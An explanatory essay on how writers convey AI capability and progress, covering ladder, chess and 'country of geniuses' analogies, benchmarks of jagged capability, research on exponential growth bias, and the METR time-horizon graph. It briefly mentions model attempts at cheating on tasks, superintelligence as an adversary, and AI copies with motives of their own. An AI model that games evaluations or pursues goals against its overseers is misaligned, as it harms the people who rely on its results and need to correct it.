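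This matters because small differences in design can lead to large differences in achievement. The usual comparison with chimps depends on that. In a talk covered by Knowledge at Wharton, Tim Urban pointed out that humans and chimps differ in only a small amount of DNA, yet humans are the chimps' complete masters. So no one can use the line to predict how far a machine would surpass Einstein at any particular task. The line does illustrate the more modest point, which is probably true, that nothing about Einstein's brain marks the end of the scale.

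### Stairs and school years

In his 2015 posts, Urban pictures intelligence as a staircase. Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016) reproduces a passage in which he asks readers to imagine a machine two steps above humans. Its advantage over us would be as great as ours over chimps. Just as a chimp can never understand that skyscrapers can be built, we could never understand what this machine does, even if it tried to explain. A machine near the top of the staircase would be as far above us as we are above ants.

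The staircase illustrates that a more intelligent mind needn't just be a faster one. A chimp given a thousand years would not design a skyscraper. But the steps have no unit, and the claim about explanations is doubtful. Chimps can't follow an explanation of a building because they can't follow explanations of much at all, whereas people have language, writing and ways of checking ideas they couldn't have thought of. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so mathematicians can confirm that an AI's proof is right even if none of them could have found it. Checking a proof falls short of understanding it, though, and no equivalent program can check a business plan or a treaty.

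In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner makes a much milder comparison, suggesting that superintelligent systems might be smarter than adults in the way that adults are smarter than an elementary schooler. A nine-year-old can follow quite a lot of what a patient adult explains. Readers who picture the child, unlike those who picture the chimp, will expect people to have some chance of supervising such a machine. Neither writer has a measurement that favours one comparison over the other.

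Aschenbrenner is better known for comparing AI models to people at different levels of schooling. He rated GPT-2 (2019) as roughly a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) as an elementary schooler and GPT-4 (2023) as a smart high schooler. He argued that another jump of the same size by 2027 could well produce models as smart as people with PhDs. Most readers know what children of these ages can do, and the dates let them see how quickly the models improved.

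The underlying graph, in the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, plots the computing power that went into each model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Aschenbrenner added the school years as labels, which he chose by asking what had impressed people about each model and at what age a child would have impressed them by doing the same. This method leaves out whatever the model did badly. GPT-2 once produced a fairly coherent story about unicorns in the Andes, but when asked for its ten favourite animals, it numbered them up to 5, went back to 3, and listed zebras twice. Many preschoolers can count to ten, though none could have written the story.

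Aschenbrenner conceded that the comparison was "difficult and flawed" and that GPT-4 was uneven, but he thought most of its weaknesses came from fixable limits on how people used it. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that putting children and models on one axis hides how different they are. A typical high schooler can't write a shopping list in iambic pentameter, but also wouldn't invent court cases for a legal brief or recommend thickening pizza sauce with glue. Parts of Kannegieter's list of things models couldn't do in 2024 are now out of date, and Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that models would soon surpass experts on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The comparison to school years worked better for forecasting exam results than for describing the models.

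GPQA is also one of the tests that people call "PhD-level". People with PhDs in other sciences barely do better than guessing on its questions, even with Google and more than half an hour. Those with PhDs in the right field get about 80%. The Live Science article *Acing this new AI exam* used the same phrase for another test, Humanity's Last Exam, when Google's Gemini 3 scored 48.4% on it. Newer models have scored far higher.

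"PhD-level" is a fair description of the questions, but it is misleading when a writer applies it to the model. A student who could answer every exam question in chemistry but never finished a piece of research wouldn't get a PhD.

### Giving up a rook

*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids the problem of the axis by describing a contest. Suppose you play chess against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. You can't predict his moves, or you would play as well as he does, but you can predict that he will win. Unless you are a master yourself, he would probably win even if he started without one of his rooks. The number of pieces he has to give up to make the game even is a rough measure of the gap between you.

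Yudkowsky and Soares are most interested in how you react when Carlsen makes a move that looks terrible. You look at the board again to find out what you missed.

Some invented numbers show why this is sensible. Suppose Carlsen leaves a piece for you to take by mistake once in 1,000 moves, and leaves one as a trap once in 50, when taking it will lose you the game in a way you can't see. When a piece seems free, the odds are 20 to 1 that it is a trap. Now suppose you see the same position in a game against a friend from the local club, who blunders once in 20 moves and sets a trap too deep for you once in 100. The odds are 5 to 1 that the piece is free, so you should take it.

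The supplement calls this idea *relative efficiency*. Alice is "instrumentally efficient" relative to Bob in some domain if Bob can't predict any of the ways she fails to steer towards her goals. She is "epistemically efficient" if he can't predict any of the ways her predictions are wrong. Alice may still make large errors, but once Bob has heard her estimate of something, he has no reason to adjust it up or down.

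Both kinds of efficiency depend on who is judging. Carlsen is efficient relative to nearly everyone, but the chess program Stockfish can find better moves than some he played. Being somewhat better than someone isn't enough to be efficient relative to them. The friend from the club may beat you most weeks and still make blunders that you correctly recognise.

The supplement illustrates the epistemic kind with share prices. Your uncle buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he loves Super Mario and is sure the company will do well. But the people selling to him have heard of Super Mario too. If nobody in finance had, the first fund to find out would have bought shares until the price went up. The price may still prove badly wrong, but your uncle can't tell in which direction. Similarly, very advanced aliens' estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun wouldn't be exact, but it would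 be silly to expect it to be 10% too low because they had forgotten how light hydrogen is.

People can sometimes beat the market, and the supplement mentions friends of its authors who made money by foreseeing how COVID lockdowns would affect share prices. A market is also an odd stand-in for a mind. It pools what thousands of people know, and those people can make money by finding its mistakes. It has no goals of its own, so it illustrates prediction but not steering. Still, it is a familiar example of something that can out-predict almost every individual without being all-knowing.

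Yudkowsky and Soares think films have given people the wrong idea of intelligence. Hollywood signals that a character is clever by making him bad at romance or giving him a British accent, and it would have a ten-year-old beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with moves too illogical for a professional to expect. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, the supposedly brilliant AI Ultron tries to exterminate life on Earth by lifting a city into the sky with rockets and dropping it, though much of the audience can think of a better plan. In December 2024 they asked GPT-4o whether Ultron had missed any more effective methods, and it produced a long list. They accept that GPT-4o may have got the ideas from the internet, but reply that Ultron could have read the internet too.

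The GPT-4o test is funny but weak evidence, since finding fault with a villain's plan is much easier than carrying out a better one. The complaint about films is still fair, because people who say they would outwit a superintelligence often describe a trick that a human opponent would anticipate.

Chess has limits as a comparison. Both players can see the whole board, the rules never change, and the armies start out equal. Skill also can't overcome every handicap. With only a king, Carlsen couldn't beat a beginner, because a lone king can't give checkmate. The comparison doesn't help with the hard part of the question, which is what resources people and a machine would each have in a real conflict.

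The chess comparison also assumes that AI is dangerous without arguing for it. A chess opponent tries to beat you because the game requires it, so readers who picture playing Carlsen have already accepted that the machine is trying to beat them. The share-price example avoids this problem because Nintendo's share price is not an opponent.

### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes such a mind as a workforce in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He imagines a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and giving people instructions, and it can work alone on tasks for days or weeks. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as a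 "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Part of the advantage comes from speed and numbers rather than the quality of each mind. At ten times human speed, a year's work takes about five weeks, and at a hundred times it takes less than four days. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses" with 50 million inhabitants who take ten mental steps for each one of ours. If the work divided up neatly, they would do as much thinking in a year as 500 million equally able people at human speed. Aschenbrenner gives similar figures of perhaps 100 million human equivalents, soon running at ten times human speed or more.

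These numbers are fairly loose illustrations. The 2026 essay says in a single sentence that AI systems can run hundreds of times faster than people and that they can take ten steps for each of ours. Amodei based his original range on how quickly models handled text in 2024, when they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. Text speed is a poor guide to how fast a model could solve scientific problems, because typing speed isn't usually what holds back a scientist who is stuck.

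Still, the picture is easier to grasp than Urban's staircase, which requires readers to imagine thoughts that no human could understand. Here they only have to accept that many good engineers get more done than one, and that software is easy to copy. The picture also fits human history, in which people became powerful by pooling what they knew.

Like Kevin Kelly, Amodei expects experiments to slow fast thinkers down, and he says that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He borrows his reasoning from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so more pilots don't help much once it has run out of planes. Extra intelligence is likewise worth less when something else is in short supply. If a drug takes ten years to develop, and researchers spend four of them thinking and six waiting for experiments and trials, making the thinking a hundred times faster cuts the four years to about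 two weeks, but the drug still takes just over six years.

He expects the geniuses to help more than this example suggests, because some delays come from a lack of ideas. Scientists have known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but they took 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. In time, the geniuses might also invent faster experiments.

The main problem with the analogy is the word "country". Amodei admits that the analogy isn't perfect, because the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something very strange. But he asks readers to imagine themselves as a national security adviser watching this country appear, which encourages them to think of it as a foreign power with its own interests. It might turn out to be that, or it might be a building full of computers doing jobs for a company's customers.

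Millions of copies of one model might also all make the same mistake at once, which rarely happens in a real country because its inhabitants differ from one another. Amodei allows for groups of copies with different specialist training, which would help, though perhaps not with weaknesses they all inherited from the original model.

### Mugs without steam

All these comparisons are easiest to apply to a mind that is good at everything. Current AI systems have *jagged capability*, which means they are far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others that people find easy.

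To measure the low points, a team at Google wrote 544 questions that people can answer without special knowledge (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so that a model can't do well by getting lucky with one wording.

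The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, those five averaged 86%. Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time on each of four questions, with its errors falling at random, gets all four right only about 89% of the time. But people who use an unreliable system do experience its errors adding up this way. For every group, at least one of the five best models' attempts was correct, so they could do the tasks but didn't do them every time. Some of the smaller and cheaper models were much worse, and the least consistent one that Kelly and colleagues plotted got fewer than a fifth of the groups completely right.

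Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers were on visual questions. More reasoning time helped much less with these than with questions about text and symbols. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions easy for people, also revealed consistent weaknesses.

The scores on Humanity's First Exam don't measure how often AI fails at easy things in general, because Kelly and colleagues looked for easy questions that models get wrong. They based each group of variants on a question where a wrong answer would look absurd and where at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once in four tries. Such questions may be getting harder to find. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the company launched the test alongside a three-week public contest, offering $50,000 in prizes for finding tasks that the best models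 still fail.

Models do at least as well as people on some visual tasks, so "AI is bad at seeing" is too simple, just as "AI is smarter than a PhD" is. In *FlowBench* (2026), people correctly answered 71.3% of questions about which objects lay within a certain distance of something, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 85.6%. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different selections of questions.

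These problems affect the ladder comparisons most. A model that does expert-level science but miscounts mugs has no single place on a staircase, and its abilities don't match those of a child at any stage of school. Yudkowsky's line is still useful for the limited purpose of showing that the human range isn't the top of the scale, and so is "PhD-level" when it refers to a particular kind of question.

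Relative efficiency holds up better because it applies within a domain. Stockfish can't count mugs at all, but anyone who thinks they have caught it in a chess blunder is almost certainly wrong. The idea also explains why the failures in Humanity's First Exam are so striking. When a model says there are five mugs without steam, an ordinary person can look at the picture, see four, and rightly trust their own eyes. The model isn't efficient relative to that person at counting mugs, even if it is at mathematics. A writer who uses Carlsen to describe an existing system therefore has to name the domain, and one who is describing a future superintelligence should say they are assuming it will no longer have such weaknesses.

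The "country of geniuses" description still holds for copying and speed, because a model with uneven abilities can still run in a million copies. The word "geniuses" is more doubtful. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and a worker gets each one right 99% of the time and never notices a mistake. The worker will finish without an error only about 37% of the time. People get around this by checking each other's work. Copies of a model can do the same, but only when the checker doesn't share the weakness that caused the mistake. If a thousand copies all misread the neon sign in the same way, none of them would catch the error.

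## Why is rapid growth hard to grasp, and what helps?

A reader who can picture a very capable machine may still have no feel for how quickly AI systems are improving. Some of the quantities writers cite as evidence of this speed have doubled many times, and people are bad at imagining where repeated doubling leads. Psychologists have studied this difficulty for about fifty years, mostly with invented number series, savings accounts and epidemics. They have found several ways to reduce it, though their results seem to conflict on how to graph the growth.

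### Adding and doubling

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in each equal period. If x₀ is the amount at the start and d is the doubling time, the amount after a time t is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

Suppose a quantity grows from 1 to 2 in one period. Someone who expects it to grow by the same amount each period will forecast 5 after four periods. If it doubles each period instead, it will reach 16. After two periods, the forecast is 3 and the actual value is 4, so anyone who checks early will think the forecast is roughly right. After ten periods, the forecast is 11 and the actual value is 1,024.

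Teachers often use two puzzles to illustrate rapid growth. In the chessboard legend, the inventor of chess asks a ruler for one grain on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The total for all 64 squares is 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 grains (Teichman and Zamir, 2022). In the pond puzzle, a weed that doubles every day covers a pond on day 30, which means it covered half on day 29. The pond is probably more useful for explaining why people notice fast growth late, since the weed covers only about 3% of the water on day 25. But Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, suspect that people treat such examples as mathematical curiosities with no equivalent in everyday life.

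### How far out people are

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate exponential growth by picturing it as closer to a straight line. In the best-known early study, from 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series of numbers. Teichman and Zamir report that 90% of the participants gave less than half the right answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

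A typical series in this research was 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, in which each number is about 2.7 times the one before. Five steps later, the series reaches about 22,000. According to Wagenaar and Timmers's *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), people correctly multiply by a constant factor, but the factor they use is far too small. Where the true factor is e^b, they use roughly e^(βb), with β usually below 0.2. For this series, they would usually multiply by at most about 1.2 at each step, reaching only about 400 after five steps.

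People don't quite think in straight lines, although psychologists often say they do. In March 2020, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar showed online workers in 43 countries three weeks of real coronavirus counts from unnamed countries, and paid them extra for accurate forecasts of the next two weeks (*Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, 2020). In the later phase of these outbreaks, cases averaged 17,450 in the fourth week and 55,934 in the fifth, but the median forecasts were 9,500 and 18,000. The typical forecast was much closer to a straight line than to the real curve, but the researchers found no evidence that it was straight.

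Showing people more data points doesn't necessarily help them grasp rapid growth. Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students at Leiden the same growth in three, five or seven numbers. Some saw 3, 20, 148, while others saw 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148. Students who saw three numbers made forecasts about three times as high as those who saw seven, probably because people judge growth from the gaps between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when there are more numbers. But the three-number group was no more sensitive to the growth rate. A writer who compares AI models two years apart may therefore give a stronger impression of growth than one who lists every release, without helping readers understand it better.

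Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made much smaller errors when they saw exponential growth presented as a falling series. For example, "the price of this job halves every year" describes the same change as "a dollar buys twice as much of this work every year", but people would probably find the falling price easier to project forward.

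The bias also affects decisions about money. In an experiment reported in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years. At 7% interest, $10,000 would become $38,000 in that time if the bank paid interest only on the original deposit, but compounding makes it about $150,000. A calculator can do the arithmetic, but it can't help with what Cordes, Foltice and Langer, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, call conceptual problems, such as not understanding how the growth works.

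### Smaller steps, doubling times and dates

The experiments most relevant to writers tested whether correcting the bias changed people's opinions. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three such experiments, run in the second half of March 2020 with Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

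In the first study, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

In the second, one group read a short warning that many people wrongly imagine cases rising at a steady pace, when the number was doubling every three days. This partly corrected their guesses about the previous week, and they supported social distancing more than a control group did. But only the warned group learned the doubling time, so the warning, the extra fact, or both could explain these differences.

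The third study avoided this problem by giving everyone the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time. The control group guessed only the number of cases 15 days ahead. The other group first wrote down guesses for four dates in between, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173% higher than the control group's, and they supported distancing and a lockdown more. In each of the last two studies, if the correction had no effect, a difference in support as large as the one observed would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

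Jäckle and Ettensperger repeated the third study in November 2020 with German politics students, 61 in the group that got help and 63 in the control group. Both groups read that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and 50,000 on 25 March, and then estimated the number for 9 April without a calculator. At that rate, infections would double five more times, to 1.6 million. The group that got help also read that the easiest method was to double the number every three days, and had spaces to write down the steps. Their estimates averaged 142% higher than the control group's.

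In this replication, the help raised support for contact restrictions by about 0.8 points on a ten-point scale. Support for closing restaurants, compulsory masks and part-time remote schooling did not change significantly, though a study this small could easily miss a modest effect. The Germans also reanalysed the American data and concluded that 10–15% of respondents had probably not read the questions properly or had clicked at random, which pushed the estimates up. The finding that smaller steps help seems to hold despite this criticism, since it appeared among the students too. The finding about opinion is weaker, because the help significantly changed support for only one of the four policies.

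How a question describes growth also affects how well people grasp it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) reports a March 2020 experiment with 459 Swiss students outside science and engineering. The students read about an imaginary country with 974 infections. Some read that infections grew by 26% a day, and others that they doubled every three days. The two rates are almost the same, because 1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 is almost exactly 2. After 30 days, the country would have about a million cases.

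When students saw the growth rate and estimated how many cases there would be, 90% guessed too low, and the median guess was 15,000. When students saw the doubling time instead, 67% guessed too low, and the median guess was 256,000. Other students estimated how long it would take to reach a million cases. Only 42% of those who saw the growth rate and 21% of those who saw the doubling time underestimated the speed. The median answer in both groups was the correct 30 days.

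Knowing about the bias seems to give little protection. After the students answered, the researchers asked them how other people had done on the same question. Of those who saw the growth rate and had to estimate the number of cases, 83% believed that others had guessed too low, though 90% of that group had done so themselves. Warning readers that "humans are bad at exponentials" probably achieves very little on its own. Giving the doubling time and asking when the quantity will pass a level the reader cares about should work better. For example, something that doubles every six months will be sixteen times as large in two years.

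### Curve or straight line?

On an ordinary linear axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, such as 0, 200, 400, so exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then shoots up at the end. Wherever the graph stops, the last doubling fills its top half, so the growth always seems to have only just taken off. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, such as 1, 10, 100. Exponential growth becomes a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

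Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) found in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* that people understand linear graphs better than logarithmic ones. They showed about 2,000 Americans the US death toll up to 18 April 2020 on either a linear or a logarithmic scale, and asked in which of two consecutive periods deaths had risen more. Their regression results imply that 84% answered correctly with the linear graph and 41% with the logarithmic one. The gap was larger for an invented infection, which nobody could have read about in the news, at 92% to 10%.

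*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) reached the opposite conclusion. Its 122 volunteers saw 20 days of an imaginary outbreak and estimated the number of cases on day 30. With growth averaging 31% a day, estimates from logarithmic graphs were close to the truth, and those from linear graphs were too low. The worst estimates came from linear graphs whose axis ran up to 10,000 instead of 1,000, because the extra range flattened the curve. The same flattening happens whenever a graph shows a small, early outbreak next to a large one. At faster growth rates, logarithmic graphs had little advantage over linear graphs whose axis fitted the data.

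In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) explained much of the conflict by asking both kinds of question in one experiment. They showed 95 students in Vilnius graphs of made-up case counts for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic. Some questions asked students to read the graph, and others asked them to predict what would happen next. The table compares their results with those of the American study.

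| Study | Task | Correct with linear axis | Correct with logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romano and colleagues | Say when US deaths rose more | 84% | 41% |
| Romano and colleagues | Say when deaths from an invented infection rose more | 92% | 10% |
| Romano and colleagues | Forecast US deaths a week ahead, within a plausible range | 41% | 30% |
| Melnik-Leroy and colleagues | Read off the number of cases on one day | 86% | 42% |
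| Melnik-Leroy and colleagues | Say when cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Melnik-Leroy and colleagues | Say which country's path another will follow | 60% | 96% |

Linear graphs work better when people have to read an amount from the axis. Many people read a logarithmic axis as if it were linear. A point halfway between 100 and 1,000 on a logarithmic axis stands for about 316, but many of the Vilnius students read it as 500. Computer science students made this mistake more often than language students (62% versus 31%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

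The logarithmic graph gives better results in the last row because the students only had to see which lines were equally steep, without reading the axis. The American forecasting question fits this explanation because people had to give a number, which meant using the axis, and those with the logarithmic graph guessed too high. The Vilnius students made the same errors when they had to forecast a number, guessing too low from the linear graph and too high from the logarithmic one. The volunteers in the Austrian experiment did better with the logarithmic axis, but the researchers had explained it to them beforehand. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, also tested whether it matters if people answer by pointing or by naming a number, and according to Melnik-Leroy and colleagues, it does.

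A short lesson seems to help. After two slides on how to read their graph, computer science students who had the logarithmic version improved from 35% to 89% correct when reading off the number of cases, while language students improved only from 50% to 58%. With the linear graph, correct answers about which country's path another would follow rose from about 61% to 93%. These gains may overstate the lesson's effect, since the students answered the same questions twice, the second graph had more labels, and there was no comparison group without the lesson.

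It is less clear whether the axis changes anyone's opinion. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*, showed 2,500 Canadians a linear graph, a logarithmic graph or no graph. The three groups were equally supportive of staying at home and equally pessimistic about when people could go back to work. The study didn't test understanding, so it doesn't contradict the results on that. There was also little room for an effect, because 54% of respondents gave the stay-at-home order the highest rating and most had probably already seen many such graphs.

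Romano and colleagues reported that people who saw the linear graph were more worried about the health crisis and wanted businesses to stay shut for longer, but were less keen on shutting them in the first place. None of these differences was statistically significant at the usual 5% level until the researchers adjusted for other variables, including whether people had understood the graph. The choice of axis had itself affected understanding, so the adjusted results are hard to interpret, and the Canadian result looks more solid.

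Writers should therefore use a linear graph to show how much something has grown, and a logarithmic graph, with extra labels and a sentence on how to read it, to show whether the growth rate is steady. Raw numbers may work better than either graph. Banerjee and colleagues found that people forecast better from raw numbers than from a graph, and tables also worked better in the Dutch experiments of the 1970s. No format removes the bias, though. In a similar experiment by Ryan and Evers (2021), 77% of predictions across both conditions were too low.

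### When people doubt the trend itself

None of these experiments used a graph of AI progress, and there are reasons to expect different results from one that did. People know what a death or a dollar is, but a score on an AI benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, means little to most of them. Lammers and colleagues suspect that daily news about the virus, and the threat it posed to participants, explain why their corrections worked when earlier ones had failed. AI worries many people, but few of them rank it as a pressing problem.

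A larger difference is that most of these experiments tell people, or at least imply, that the growth will continue. Wagenaar and Timmers asked for the value "provided that the process goes on uninhibited", which makes a low guess a mistake. Outside the laboratory, nobody can guarantee that growth will continue uninhibited. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most real examples of exponential growth eventually meet some limit, so a logistic curve may describe them better over the long run. Such a curve looks exponential at first and then levels off, as the weed's growth must when it has covered the pond.

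The pandemic also shows how an outdated doubling time can mislead. In late March 2020, the lesson was that US cases were doubling every three days. Anyone who applied that rate to the US death toll of 39,014 on 18 April would have forecast about 197,000 deaths a week later. The actual number was 54,256, so a guess of 50,000 made without the formula would have been much closer.

Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether a trend will continue, speed up or slow down. The doubling formula can't settle that, because it takes the doubling time as given. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. Even assuming that AI systems had beaten human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the median expert put the chance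 at 20.5% and the median superforecaster at 18%. These forecasts are more than a year old, but the differences between them didn't come from mistakes in multiplication. Neither do disputes over the doubling times that METR publishes for the length of tasks AI models can complete, or over whether AI is now where the coronavirus was in February 2020.

It is therefore unfair to accuse everyone who expects AI progress to slow down of exponential growth bias. Some do have it, and a writer can find out by asking how large a quantity that has just grown from 1 to 2 will be after three more periods if it keeps doubling. Someone who answers 5 needs help with the arithmetic, while someone who answers 16 and still expects the growth to stop needs evidence about chips, money and research.

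## What does the best-known graph of AI progress show, and how is it misread?

Writers who claim that AI is improving fast most often cite a graph from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. Each dot represents an AI model, with its release date on the horizontal axis and its *time horizon* on the vertical axis. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The vertical axis is usually logarithmic, and the dots lie close to a rising straight line.

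Models soon got nearly full marks on each older benchmark, a point known as saturation. Researchers kept replacing these tests with harder ones whose scores meant something different, so no one could plot progress as a single line. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR got around this by placing every task on one scale, the time it takes a person. GPT-2 could then go on the same graph as models that write complex programs.

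### From stopwatch to curve

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. If several people finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, so one hour and four hours give two hours rather than two and a half. If nobody finishes or tries a task, researchers estimate the time. In early 2026, the roughly 230 tasks ranged from single steps that take a second to projects that take more than 20 hours.

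A model then attempts the same tasks several times each, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Staff check suspicious passes for cheating. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to this decline. The formula that METR uses can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half whatever β is. The time horizon is therefore the point where the curve crosses 50%.

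For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, that point was 2 hours 17 minutes. METR also reported that GPT-5 would succeed 80% of the time on 25-minute tasks (quoted in tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong). These two figures give a β of about 0.8. With that value, the curve predicts that GPT-5 will succeed on about 89% of ten-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour ones.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 fails at a two-hour task, asking it to try again may therefore not help.

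### Eleven hours or 116

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, roughly tripling each year. Growth has been faster since then. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 revision, put it at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

These rates soon lead to very different horizons. A horizon of one hour grows to about 11 hours in two years if it doubles every seven months, and to about 116 hours if it doubles every three and a half months. The first is a long day's work for a person, and the second is nearly three working weeks.

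In a later post for METR, one of the paper's main authors said that its most important results were the slope of the line and the date when it would reach one month of work, or 167 hours. On the original trend, that date was in 2030. At the faster rate, a model that could already do 40-hour tasks would reach the one-month mark in about seven months.

### Why it spread

The graph measures progress in hours, a unit everyone knows, unlike a benchmark score. It also reduces seven years of AI progress to one straight line that anyone can extend.

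The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors and AI researchers studying the METR graph, and AI companies competing for its highest dot. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks we can learn almost nothing of substance from it, but he also quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

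In February 2026 MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI", and The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) repeated the description. Sydney Von Arx of METR told the magazine that people were reading too much into the graph in many ways, the journalist Derek Thompson reported. Several of these mistakes come from the familiar unit that made the graph popular.

### Whose hours?

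People can easily misread a two-hour horizon as meaning that an AI can work alone for two hours. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week* told readers that METR tracks how long AI systems can work before they make mistakes, and called this AI's "growing attention span".

The hours on the graph measure how long a task takes a human expert. When a model succeeds, it is typically several times faster than a person, so it might finish a two-hour task in half an hour. A model that runs all night doesn't necessarily have a long horizon, because METR counts something as one long task only if people couldn't easily split it into independent pieces. A set of 1,000 one-hour maths problems therefore counts as 1,000 one-hour tasks. Debugging a complicated system is a better example of a long task, if each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier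 repairs.

Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) made a different mistake when it reported that AI was "getting twice as good" about every seven months. A task that takes a person twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard for a model. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

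Models passed through most of this easy stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 was at 4 minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 was at 40 minutes (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Some of the growth in those 21 months may therefore reflect the choice of scale. The easy stretch can't explain the even faster growth since then, because the newer models were already past it.

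Doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work people can hand over, either. A model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may take a person longer to sort out.

### Eight hours and a day's work

According to METR, an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model could do anybody's job, although some readers conclude this because eight hours is a full working day. One reason is that the people METR timed knew nothing about the project beforehand. They were more like freelancers new to the job than like employees, who might do the same work much faster.

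The tasks also come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR's researchers applied the same method to other kinds of tasks, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of the models' poor image processing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's usual tasks, and a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter would be three to seven minutes. The METR author quoted above puts the horizon of a related model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

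Most jobs are also messier than the tests, because they involve other people and no program can grade the results. When METR launched the graph in March 2025, it noted that models couldn't reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant. Its November 2026 update included tasks that call for more judgment. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

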